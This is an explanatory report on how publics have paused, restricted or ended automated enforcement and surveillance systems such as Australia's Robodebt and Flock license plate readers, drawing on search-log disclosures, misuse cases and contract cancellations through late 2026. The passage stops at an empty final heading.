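# How publics have rejected and rolled back automated enforcement and surveillance technologies

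## What automated coercive technologies are and what counts as a rollback

Automated coercive technologies are systems that partly automate how an authority detects, identifies, scores or penalises people, or uses force on them. Speed cameras are the most familiar kind. Others read license plates for the police, compare faces with a watchlist, flag benefit claimants as likely fraudsters or send out debt notices, and a few can injure people. Governments have mostly adopted these systems to save money and staff, or to catch offences that officers would miss, but have repeatedly had to give them up.

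A rollback is a decision to pause, restrict, withdraw or ban such a system while approval is pending or after officials have approved or used it. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 government decision systems that agencies had paused or cancelled.

### Coercion by an authority

Philosophers disagree about what coercion is. The older view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces from Aquinas to the 1960s, ties it to the state's enforcement of law, by direct force or by punishing people who break it. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen considered an act coercive if the authority would carry it out against a person's will, using physical force if he resisted. He counted confiscating property as well as detaining people. In 1969 Robert Nozick shifted the focus to threats. Roughly, one party coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence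 that makes some action less attractive, and the other party holds back partly for that reason. *Coercion as enforcement* calls these the "enforcement" and "pressure" approaches, and defends the first as more fundamental.

A speed camera coerces in both senses. The warning sign pressures drivers to choose a lower speed, and the authority can collect the fine whether or not the driver agrees. A debt notice about income from five years ago is nearly all enforcement, because the recipient can no longer choose differently. A license plate reader records passing vehicles in a database that police can search. It does neither by itself, but it belongs in the category because officers who can stop and arrest people act on what it records.

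A chatbot that gives bad advice, however harmful, is not a coercive technology, because it isn't backed by an authority that can compel people. This distinction matters when reading *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) and *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), two studies closely related to rollbacks, because they mix police and welfare systems with chatbots and hiring software.

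### The four steps

Enforcement involves four jobs: detecting a possible offence, identifying or selecting a person, deciding what to do about that person, and imposing the consequence. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) uses three stages, surveillance, analysis and action. Its analysis stage covers both identifying a suspect and judging them, but it helps to separate these tasks because machines often do the identifying while people still do the judging. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a similar four-part scheme for automation in general: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

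| Family | Detecting | Identifying or selecting | Deciding | Imposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cameras | Machine | Machine, from the plate and the vehicle register | Usually a person checks; some countries automate it | Ticket by post |
| Police surveillance and identification | Machine | Machine, by plate, face or risk score | Officer | Officer |
| Automated debt and fraud systems | Machine, from mismatched or suspicious records | The agency already has the name | Fixed rule, or a caseworker who sees a score | Demand for money, or loss of benefit |
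| Remotely controlled armed robots and drones | Person, through the machine's sensors | Person | Person | Machine |

Traffic cameras come closest to full automation. Hartzog and colleagues describe a red-light camera that triggers when a car drives into the junction on red, though many cameras ignore cars that are only a tenth or two of a second late. The camera photographs the car as it enters and again in the middle of the junction, and records the date, time and speed. Software can then look up the plate, find the owner's address, and print and mail the ticket.

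American programmes usually add human review to the third step. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide* (2023) calls for staff to check that only one vehicle was in the detection zone and that the plate is legible. Some places require two reviewers, with a supervisor to settle disagreements. In the City of Minneapolis's pilot programme (2025), each notice names the traffic agent who reviewed the violation, and a first violation brings only a warning. The second step is harder where the law holds the driver liable instead of the owner, because the agency may have to match a photograph of the driver as well as read the plate. Some jurisdictions have dismissed up to 20 percent of recorded violations because the driver and the registered owner were not of the same sex.

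Police identification tools stop earlier, at an alert, and a person decides whether to act on it. Joh (2016), in *The New Surveillance Discretion*, described a scenario in which an officer's body camera scans a crowd, software alerts the officer to people on a watchlist, and police follow up. The alert gives police a reason to act, and the encounter can go wrong before anyone has checked it. *Defund the Police Algorithms*, in The Nation, describes a civil rights lawyer in California whom police stopped after a plate reader alert. He cleared the matter up fairly quickly, and the article describes him as fortunate. Risk scores rank people or places by predicted offending, fraud or danger, and so select them before anyone has detected an offence.

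Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits, was almost entirely automated. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights and compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the system treated the person as having under-reported and asked them to prove otherwise. Anyone who did not received a demand for repayment.

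Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the system wrongly shows $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the thirteen fortnights when she earned nothing. The system detected discrepancies by subtracting reported earnings from averaged income, and the default decision went against anyone who could not produce old payslips.

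Robots are an unusual family because they differ in which tasks they automate. Knightscope's K5, a 300-pound security robot that Hartzog and colleagues discuss, can scan 1,500 license plates a minute and alert the police, so it works as a mobile plate reader. Remote-controlled armed robots reverse the usual division of labour. San Francisco debated in 2022 whether police could use such robots for deadly force. A human operator would watch, select the target and decide whether to use force, and the robot would only deliver it.

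### How much of this is AI

Automated coercive technologies rely on artificial intelligence less than the current debate suggests. Robodebt was not an AI system, as Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* points out. The Royal Commission that examined it described "a system of business rules" that could take only its defined actions, as iTnews reported in *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Automated decision-making is older than AI, and the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* counts programs that calculate a rate of payment from a formula as examples. A basic red-light camera needs a sensor, a clock and a register of owners, and a person drives a remotely controlled robot from elsewhere. Face recognition, by contrast, depends on models trained on large sets of images, and the magazine Bolts, in *Everything, Everywhere,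 All at Once Surveillance*, describes current plate readers as AI-enhanced video analytics.

Formal definitions do not settle which systems count as AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) follows the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and counts any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence a physical or virtual environment. Taken literally, that includes Robodebt. Samples differ too. Johnson and colleagues include hand-coded rules alongside machine learning, while *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) excluded incidents that did not specifically involve an AI system. A finding about withdrawn "algorithms" may therefore rest partly on fixed rules whose mistakes a claimant could find by hand.

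### Degrees of rollback

Rollbacks differ in how hard they are to reverse. A pause is the easiest to reverse, because the equipment and legal authority stay in place and the agency can restart the system on its own. A restriction keeps the system running, but for fewer purposes, in fewer places or with less data. Non-renewal lets a supplier's contract lapse at its end date, without a dispute and without committing anyone to future action. Early termination is a stronger rejection, because one side has to break a running agreement and perhaps pay to do so, but the authority may still sign with a competitor soon after. A ban removes permission to use the system, so bringing it back requires a new law or vote, or a higher level of government that overrides the ban. A ban with redress also addresses the system's past effects, through repayment, compensation or the correction of old decisions.

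The contract can determine which of these is possible. After employees protested, Google did not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Protests against Project Nimbus, the company's contract with the Israeli government, failed. Pi and colleagues attribute this partly to terms that prevent Google from withdrawing its services.

Robodebt is the best argument against counting a pause as a ban. The responsible department paused the scheme in January 2017, after public criticism of its accuracy and suggestions that it was unlawful. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it. It ran for over two more years, until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of its income averaging did not comply with social security legislation. A pause leaves the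 agency in place, and often in control of what reviewers see. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 review.

From 2019, the government went much further. It stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, cancelled its earlier demands and refunded what it had over-collected. Such withdrawal with redress is unusual. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an owner abandoned a system already in use, the owner did not revisit the harmful decisions.

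Published counts do not clearly separate these degrees of rollback. Redden and colleagues combine paused and cancelled systems in one total, and 18 of their cases are pre-emptive bans or moratoria (suspensions that may or may not end). Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one user dropped it, so they include the predictive policing software PredPol even though only some of the dozens of American police departments that had used it gave it up. *To Build or Not to Build?* is stricter and excludes systems that their owners updated or reintroduced. Success rates from these studies are therefore not directly comparable.

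### Objections to performance and objections to power

Some people want a system removed because it misreads plates, bills people for debts they don't owe or does nothing about crime. Others would object even if it worked perfectly, because they do not think the authority should have that power. The lawyer in The Nation's article joined a campaign to ban plate readers in Oakland partly because of their errors, but also because he thought they made policing more invasive. Johnson and colleagues argue more generally that a more effective surveillance tool could still speed up incarceration or the separation of families. Pi and colleagues found the same kind of objection in disputes over public surveillance and military uses, where challengers thought the use was wrong however well the technology performed.

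According to the federal guide, speed cameras cut road deaths and injuries by 20 to 37 percent, so drivers who reject them are often objecting to something other than their effectiveness. Hartzog and colleagues make a more principled version of this objection. They argue that legislators wrote many laws tacitly assuming that officers would miss some offences and forgive others, so a machine that catches every offence changes what the law demands.

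The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson sorts American attitudes to police technology along similar lines in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (2021). People with a "trust" lens leave the police to manage their own tools, while those with a "technocratic" lens rely on rules and audits to deal with foreseeable errors. Those with a "trap" lens expect any new surveillance power to reinforce old hierarchies, and they tend to want a ban. Ferguson finds all three lacking. Under his own "tyrant" lens, people assume that the authorities will abuse the power but don't necessarily demand a ban. They allow some technologies, provided that local institutions and enforceable rights can check them.

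Whether people object to a system's errors or to its power affects how long a rollback is likely to last. A supplier can answer complaints about errors with a better product, and a city that cancelled over accuracy has little reason to refuse it. For people who object to the power, the improved version is worse. Campaigns rarely keep the two objections separate. Pi and colleagues found that challenges often begin with one unfair decision and widen to the system's design and the institution behind it. Objections about legality fit neither category well. Averaging was inaccurate, but it finally stopped because of advice that it broke the law.

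### Who "the public" is

Pi and colleagues distinguish affected individuals, public-interest groups, employees and professional bodies, and regulators who take up a complaint. Disputes over enforcement systems also involve residents who attend council meetings, voters, and governments that claim to speak for all of them, as when a state legislature overrides a city that wants to keep its cameras. The people a system has harmed have the best evidence but may be few, poor or unaware that a machine was involved. Voters can settle a dispute, though many have never received a notice or been stopped.

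The public does not always want these technologies removed. In one survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 60 percent of Indian respondents supported using face recognition to identify protesters. Unless there was a vote, "the public rejected it" usually means that some part of the public objected and found a way to influence the outcome.

Three questions follow. What drove the reversals: errors, cost, illegality, or unwillingness to hand over the power at all? Which routes (contracts, ballots, refusal to pay, courts, audits, and laws requiring prior approval) worked, and for whom? How much of the record, which mostly concerns cameras, databases and fixed rules, applies to AI systems that an authority allows to make decisions and perhaps use force?

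## How the public finds out what a system does

People can only object to a system they know about, and some systems are much easier to notice than others. The owner of a speeding car gets a fine in the post, and Robodebt's targets got letters asking for old payslips. Drivers get no such notice when a license plate reader records them. A police officer could look up the same woman's plate every night for a year without her finding out, and the council that pays for the cameras might not know either.

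Outsiders have learned a lot about license plate readers because the largest American network logs who searched its database, when, and for what stated reason. Police departments are public bodies, so residents can request their logs under public records laws. Typically, someone becomes suspicious and requests the log, and a reporter or volunteer turns thousands of rows into something readable. If the searches contradict what officials have promised, residents take them to whoever can switch the cameras off. The process can stall at any of these steps.

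### What the cameras record and who can search them

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, has more than 120,000 cameras on American roads, which scan license plates about 20 billion times a month. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that police can type in a plate number and see where cameras recorded the car. They can also search by description, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers, or put a plate on a "hot list" and get an alert whenever a camera spots it. Flock does not require officers to have a warrant.

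Flock says each police department decides whether to share its cameras with chosen partners, the rest of the state or the whole national network. But Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) found that many city officials learned only afterwards how widely they had been sharing. WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands* reports that officers in a small Indiana town with three Flock cameras searched 63 times for the plate of Bob Sklar, a critic of his local government. Each search covered between 11,235 and about 98,000 devices.

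### What a search log contains

Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* describes two main logs. An agency's "organization" log covers searches by its own officers and lists the officer's name, the plate, the reason given and any case number. Its "network" log covers searches that other agencies ran on its cameras. Some agencies also publish a heavily redacted log on a web page. Residents can also request the sharing settings to check whether they match the department's policy.

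The network log has been more useful to outsiders. A nationwide search left an entry with every agency whose cameras it covered, several thousand in all. If just one of them answered a request for its log, a resident of one state could find out what police in another were doing, even if those police refused to release anything.

Cris van Pelt built the website Have I Been Flocked?, which pools logs of Flock searches that agencies have released. Visitors can type in a plate to see who has searched for it. The site holds records of about 243 million searches for 4.7 million plates. A match means that a Flock user typed in that plate, not that a camera recorded the car or that police suspected the driver. Finding no match is weak evidence that nobody searched for the plate, because few governments release their logs readily.

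### Searches for immigration enforcement

The first big disclosure came from the police department in Danville, Illinois. Anonymous researchers requested its network log and gave it to the technology news site 404 Media. In May 2025, the site published *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, which counted more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock. Officers around the country ran the searches for it and entered reasons such as "immigration" or "ICE WARRANT".

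Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide* noted that the log covered June 2024 to May 2025 and that Illinois law prohibits using plate reader data for immigration enforcement. A Texas newsroom independently reviewed the same data for The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE*. The figure of 4,000 is still rough because it leaves out searches where officers typed something vaguer and includes some that reporters could only classify as potentially about immigration.

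In August 2025, logs from three more police departments showed that Customs and Border Protection had been searching more than 80,000 cameras itself. One of the departments said in 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* that it had not known it was sharing data with the agency. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, who had earlier denied having federal contracts, acknowledged pilot programmes with two federal agencies and said that some of the company's statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". Flock ended the pilots.

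Local reporters have used the same method on a smaller scale. City policy in Mountain View, California, required the police to approve each outside agency individually, but the Mountain View Voice found that more than 250 unapproved agencies had searched the city's data roughly 600,000 times in about a year. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), Flock had silently enabled statewide searching on 29 of Mountain View's 30 cameras. The police chief shut down all 30 cameras.

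### Officers who tracked people they knew

Marci Bakely of Georgia couldn't work out how her former boyfriend, Michael Steffman, always knew where she was. She had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. Steffman, the police chief of a nearby town, eventually told her he had looked her up on Flock, but only once. When she entered her plate on Have I Been Flocked? she found hundreds of searches over about 13 months, many between midnight and 4 a.m. He had searched for her and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before a trial.

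Her case opens the Washington Post's August 2026 investigation. The Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system, and the rest involved competing products. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, a former partner, a former partner's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. The reporters read thousands of pages of court documents and internal police reports and interviewed seven alleged victims.

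This was a collection of known cases, many of which local media had already covered. The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, had compiled some of them. Nobody checked a random sample of searches to see how many were legitimate, so the total is a minimum and can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse. It also includes both convictions and accusations not yet tested in court.

Later counts are higher, partly because they include more kinds of cases. WDRB reported more than 70, including employees on leave during an investigation. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) lists 197 incidents, including some wrongful stops after a camera error.

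### Pflugerville

Police in Pflugerville, Texas, a city near Austin, had used Flock cameras since 2020. The contract ran out on 31 July 2026, but the cameras stayed on while the city negotiated an extension. *Tell Pflugerville City Council*, a campaign letter from Ground Game Texas, put the price of keeping 28 cameras for two more years at $175,000.

A resident, Sam Aly, then filed a request under the Texas Public Information Act (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*). The records he obtained showed that over six months, 459 outside organisations had run nearly 1.6 million searches that included Pflugerville's cameras. Some of these organisations were in other states. Flock's website listed only 78 organisations with access, all in Texas, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*.

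The 1.6 million figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an officer in another state who searches the whole network for a stolen car adds one entry to Pflugerville's log, even if the car has never been to Texas. The gap between 459 and 78 was more damaging. Police policy allowed access only to approved partners, and the city had heard that statewide and national sharing wasn't happening. Council member Jonathan Coffman said the city manager had told him staff had checked the settings and found them correctly set to block that sharing. "It happened anyway," Coffman wrote. This is the city's account of the fault, relayed by one council member.

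The city manager soon had staff cover the lenses, before the council met. More than 150 people wrote to demand an end to the contract, and on 25 August the council voted unanimously to end it. The contract had already lapsed, so this was technically a decision not to renew. The police chief still called plate readers a valuable tool but said his department had lost confidence in the supplier. The mayor remained open to other suppliers with better safeguards. In October the council passed new rules on AI, surveillance tools and data sharing. *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (Leh, 2026) links these rules to the Flock dispute.

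Such a disclosure doesn't always lead a city to drop its cameras. In nearby Kyle, a council member pointed out that outside agencies had searched the city's data more than 1.5 million times in under three months, a faster rate than in Pflugerville. *Kyle voters could decide future of Flock cameras* (Bitonel, 2026) reports that the council voted 6–1 to keep its 47 cameras and two drones. My best guess is that trust made the difference. Pflugerville's log contradicted the city's own settings, and Flock lost the police chief's support as a result.

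### When there is no log to request

Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot was much harder to discover, and it ran for over a year before the public learned of it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built models that predicted where serious violent crime was likely, and the police sent patrols there. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) describes a 12-month experiment in which officers patrolled a new set of predicted locations each week.

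A resident might have noticed more patrol cars on her street, but she couldn't have known whether a software prediction or a police commander's ordinary decision had sent them. Nobody received a ticket or a letter. The models predicted locations and not individuals, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project* stresses. This made the system less intrusive but also less visible, because a resident had no file under her own name to ask for.

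The university institute behind the project defended the pilot in a June 2020 statement, six months after it had ended. The institute reported a 34 percent drop in serious violent crime in the targeted areas and only four arrests during the extra patrols, according to Route Fifty (2020). Those figures may be right, but they came from the institution that built the tool, and residents had nothing like Flock's network log to check them against. The mayor said the city had no plans to restart the pilot, StateScoop reported, and an ordinance now restricts predictive policing there. Opposition came too late to affect the pilot, though it may have kept the system from coming back.

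### Flock's reply

Flock argues that its cameras do far more good than harm. Langley (2026) writes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the technology assists in more than one million solved crimes a year, and that in July 2026 alone it detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. Gioino (2026) reports in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* that the company puts the number of missing people located over a year at about 10,000. These numbers are hard to interpret because the company has elsewhere claimed only that it helps officers *investigate* a million crimes a year, and none of the figures shows how many cases police would have solved without the cameras.

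The company also says that abuse is rare. It has 140,000 active users, so 46 cases would be about one user in 3,000. An investor in Flock called this "an infinitesimally small number". But the 46 include only officers who were caught, and the American Civil Liberties Union (2026) objects that nobody knows whether the company's auditing tools catch 95 percent of violators or 5 percent. If they catch 5 percent, there would be 920 offenders, or about one user in 150.

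On 13 August 2026, roughly a week after the Post's report, Flock announced new safeguards. Most of them made existing options compulsory.

| Safeguard | Before | Announced in August 2026 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention | 30 days by default | Seven days by default | Existing customers keep their current periods |
| Case code for each search | Optional since July 2025 | Required by the end of 2026 | Officers can bypass it in an emergency, subject to later review |
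| Audit Assistance, software that flags unusual searches | Optional since April 2026 | Required by the end of 2026, with automatic lockouts | The reviewer may be the police chief |
| Limits on outside searches | Blocked keywords and a menu of offences | Each agency chooses which offences outsiders may search for | The searching officer selects the offence |

Langley said he had held off because he expected local lawmakers to make the options compulsory, but they hadn't. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) quotes Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project, who welcomed the case code but saw no reason for the system to have lacked it before. The ACLU was more critical, noting that officers had evaded an earlier filter by typing "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason for a search. A case code should be harder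 to fake if someone checks it against the case file.

The Institute for Justice wants searches to require a judge's warrant. Flock's defenders reply that police often need a location immediately. *Flock tightens guardrails* (Capelouto, 2026) notes that businesses and homeowner associations also buy the cameras, often with less oversight. Rules for police departments do little to regulate those cameras.

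### Whether the logs prevented misuse

Langley replied to the Post that Flock had "found cops that abused their power". The claim has some merit, because an officer can't easily explain away 600 timestamped searches. Without a log, most of these cases would probably have come down to one person's word against a police officer's.

For years, though, the logs did little to deter misuse, even in cases that anyone reading them would have noticed. The Institute for Justice lists an officer in Lufkin, Texas, whom prosecutors accuse of running over 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances. After a reporter asked about him, a sheriff's office in Louisiana fired a deputy who had looked up his former fiancée thousands of times over several years.

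Often nobody was reading the search logs. The Barbed Wire reported that a council member in San Marcos, Texas, said police had carried out no audits of Flock use, despite a 2022 policy requiring them. During a lawsuit in Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that officers had entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer had repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason.

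Automated review looks more promising. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that Savannah's police department fired six employees in August 2026 after Flock's audit function alerted it to misuse. WDRB found that departments credited internal audits in most of the cases it reviewed. Dozens of the Institute for Justice's entries date from July to September 2026, after Flock had launched the review tool and while reporters were paying attention. I think this reflects old misuse coming to light more than a sudden wave of new misuse, though the dates alone can't prove it. Seeing colleagues lose their jobs may also deter officers from misusing the system, but the logs can't measure this because a search that an officer decides against leaves no entry.

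### What happens when access narrows

Flock has removed much of what made the network logs useful to outsiders. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) quotes December 2025 emails in which the company told customers that these logs would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched for or the reasons they typed. WDRB dates the change to the summer of 2026. Flock had promised that every search and its reason would stay permanently in the log of each agency whose cameras were searched. The company says the agency that ran the search still has the full record.

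404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported that several police departments had released unredacted logs, exposing millions of searched plates and many active investigations. Flock says that activists used such data to identify undercover officers by name, and that nearly 200 law enforcement leaders complained. Flock then hid plates and names from the police departments that lease the cameras as well as from the public, though hiding them only from the public would have dealt with much of the problem.

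A department that wants to check an outside search must now contact the agency that ran it. Have I Been Flocked?'s *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* points out that some 6,000 agencies run more than 10,000 searches a day, so checking them this way would require many phone calls.

Residents face other obstacles. Sklar's town confirmed an alert existed on his car but refused to name the officer behind it, and the county sheriff's office claimed all Flock data was exempt from disclosure. North Richland Hills, Texas, quoted $2.3 million for its records, according to Hill Country News' *Texas city charges $2 million for Flock records* (2026). In its guide for agencies, Flock suggests they consider redacting search reasons, negotiating a shorter period and asking for a fee upfront.

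The narrower logs still list the agencies that searched, so Aly could count 459 of them in Pflugerville. They are much less useful to someone in Bakely's position, because other towns' logs no longer contain her plate. She would need the full log from the department that ran the searches, which was headed by the man tracking her.

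## Ending the contract: license plate readers in the United States

Most American cities that have removed license plate readers did so by ending a rental agreement. Pflugerville's council ended its agreement in one meeting, and elsewhere a letter from a sheriff or police chief has often been enough. The Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a database of local governments that have cancelled a plate reader contract or let one lapse since the start of 2025. On 22 October 2026 it listed 284, 205 of which had ended their contracts since the start of August.

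### Why a rented system is easier to end

Flock, which supplied nearly all the cameras in the database, rents them out. Riverside County, California, describes a flat annual fee that covers the camera, pole, solar panel, mobile connection, software and repairs. If the police don't renew, Flock takes the cameras away. Because a city has to find the money for the fee each year, it has to keep deciding whether the cameras are worth it. If it owned them, it could leave them running for years for little more than the cost of upkeep, and switching them off would mean writing off the purchase price.

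Some contracts are much easier to leave than others, and a contract's length matters most to a campaign that starts early in the term. Flock Safety's order form for the police in Monroe, Washington, runs for 24 months and then renews for another 24. Its form for Shrewsbury, Missouri, commits the city to 60 months at $20,000 a year, so a resident who objected in the first spring would wait more than four years for the contract to expire.

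The renewal clause determines what happens if nobody acts. Under the terms on file with the City of Everett, Washington, the contract renews automatically unless one side gives notice at least 30 days before it ends, so a divided or inattentive council keeps its cameras. By contrast, under a 2026 order form for four plate readers from Flock Safety (2026), the agreement continues only if someone gives notice to renew it. In San Marcos, Texas, the council tied on whether to renew in December 2025, and the San Marcos Daily Record's *City declines Flock Safety renewal* reports that the tie was enough to end the arrangement.

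Leaving before the end date is harder. Everett's terms let one side terminate if the other commits a material breach, which doesn't help a council that has changed its mind. Fort Bend County (2024), in Texas, obtained a more useful clause that lets it leave at any time, without penalty, if it fails to budget enough money for the contract. A council with a clause like that can leave by cutting the contract from its annual budget.

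In September 2026, the city council of Manvel, a small city near Houston, passed a single motion that removed the cameras from the next budget, told staff to give Flock 30 days' notice and had the lenses covered within two days, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Flock cameras*. The vote was 6–0. Many of the same members had approved the 21 cameras in 2024 (Jones, 2026, *Manvel city council votes to end Flock camera use*).

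Some cities pay to end their contracts. Insight's *Quotation* (2023), a reseller's offer to Troy, Michigan, priced a two-year term at about $140,000 and stated that Flock charged a fee for early termination. In Bandera, Texas, the council voted 3–2 to cancel, and residents were later angry to learn of a $17,000 payment to Flock. One of them told the Bandera Bulletin that a company representative and a council member had repeatedly promised that cancelling would cost nothing. Sums like these can embarrass a small town, but scrapping a system it had bought outright would cost far more.

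Who has the authority to decide also matters. Councils usually control the money, while police chiefs and sheriffs run the cameras and can switch them off the same day. The City of Mountain View (2026) announced that its council terminated its contract in February 2026, three weeks after the police chief had switched the cameras off. In Denver, the mayor's office had more control than the council. The council voted 12–0 in May 2025 against extending a contract for 111 plate readers, after the mayor had withdrawn his support. But Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025) reports that his office still planned to prolong the existing pilot while a task force gathered opinions.

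### From a few cities to three a day

Exits from license plate reader contracts were slow at first. Austin let its contract expire at the end of June 2025, two years after its council had approved the cameras over strong local opposition, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Oak Park and Evanston, both in Illinois, ended theirs that August and September, after a state investigation into data sharing. The Institute for Justice lists about 20 exits in 2025, half of them in December, and about 60 more from January to July 2026. Another 205 exits followed.

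Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, found the same jump. It counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 alone, four times as many as in July (TechSpot, 2026). The two counts aren't interchangeable because Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions, while the Institute for Justice leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another supplier.

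In August, The Washington Post published its investigation of officers who had tracked women, Flock announced new safeguards, and the governor of Texas cut off state money. The effects of these events are hard to separate. Some officials named the national coverage as their reason for cancelling. Sterling, Illinois, cited growing misuse around the country, and Barnstable, Massachusetts, voted 7–3 to leave because Flock's new safeguards "fell short". Better record-keeping may account for a little of the rise, since the Institute for Justice launched its database on 26 August and reporters were by then looking for cancellations, but it can hardly account for a fourfold increase in a month.

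### How they left, who decided and why

The Institute for Justice labels each exit by form.

| Form of exit | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 199 | 70% | Henrico County, Virginia, left months before the end date |
| Lapse at expiry | 56 | 20% | Wylie, Texas, voted not to renew after 700 residents signed a petition |
| Cancelled before the cameras went into use | 15 | 5% | Hillsborough, North Carolina, cancelled during installation |
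| Removal from the budget | 14 | 5% | Dane County, Wisconsin, cut the money by 32 votes to 1 |

The list probably overcounts early terminations. It includes Pflugerville, whose contract had already run out, and Erlanger, Kentucky, whose council voted not to renew. Still, a striking number of places left before they had to. Oshkosh, Wisconsin, rescinded its contract one day after approving it. The database also includes some lapses that hadn't happened yet when they were counted. Richmond, Virginia, for example, will not renew a contract that ends in July 2027.

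The 30 exits from October 2026 give a fair idea of who makes these decisions. Elected councils and boards voted for 14 of them, mayors decided two, and six entries name only the city, town or county. The other eight decisions came from sheriffs or police chiefs, who had been using the cameras. Four of them cited cost, privacy, their own standards or a review of the system, and the other four pointed to the public's concerns. The police chief in Martinsville, Virginia, who made the same choice a month earlier, said "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system".

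Most of the reasons given in October were public opposition, privacy, and distrust of Flock or other agencies. Money or usefulness comes up in six of the 30 entries. Commissioners in Rowan County, North Carolina, thought they could spend the fee better elsewhere, and the sheriff's office in Madison County, Georgia, concluded that the costs outweighed the benefits. Cumberland, Rhode Island, left after someone sued over a false arrest. A county in Missouri left because Flock's representatives didn't attend a meeting.

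None of the 30 entries mentions federal agents, although federal access was a common complaint earlier in the year. At least five places that ended their contracts between February and June 2026 gave it as their reason, including Dutchtown, Missouri, and Woodburn, Oregon, where an audit had revealed access by Immigration and Customs Enforcement. By the autumn, officials more often spoke of trust in general. However, the entries are one-line summaries by an organisation that is suing two cities over the cameras, and an official who wants to save money may find it convenient to attribute the decision to residents.

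A small number of opponents can be enough to end a contract. Commissioners in Davidson County, North Carolina, terminated theirs after 14 people spoke against it at a hearing.

### How large a share 284 is

Flock says that more than 5,000 communities use its products. The 284 local governments that left over nearly two years equal a little under 6 percent of that number. The comparison is loose because Flock's figure covers users of any of its products, and the company hasn't explained what it counts as a community. Also, 15 of the 284 governments had never put the cameras into use. Flock also says that about 7,000 law enforcement agencies use its equipment, which would lower the share to 4 percent.

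The list includes Newport, Kentucky, and Newburgh, New York, twice each. It dates South Portland's exit to June 2025, although Richie (2026), in *South Portland will stop using Flock cameras*, reported the vote in June 2026. It also includes San Marcos, even though the city was looking for a replacement supplier. More seriously, it omits some large places, including Dallas and Los Angeles. Los Angeles police had ended a Flock contract, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows*. The count was also soon out of date. In early November, Old Town, Maine, became the first community in the Bangor area to ban plate readers, as Turman (2026) reported in *Old Town bans automatic license plate reader cameras*. One in eighteen is best read as a rough minimum for governments, and it doesn't measure how many cameras were turned off.

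Flock says it is still growing. A spokesperson told reporters that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one so far in 2026. The company didn't disclose how many new customers it had, and the ratio is hard to reconcile with the trackers' counts. Secure Justice had counted 165 exits in almost eight months of 2026. Ten times that would be 1,650 new cities, about a third of all the communities Flock says it serves. The claim could be accurate if Flock counted only contracts that lapsed at their end date and left out early terminations, which make up most of the Institute for Justice's list. It also dates from around the end of August, before most of the autumn's exits.

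### Why one exit leads to another

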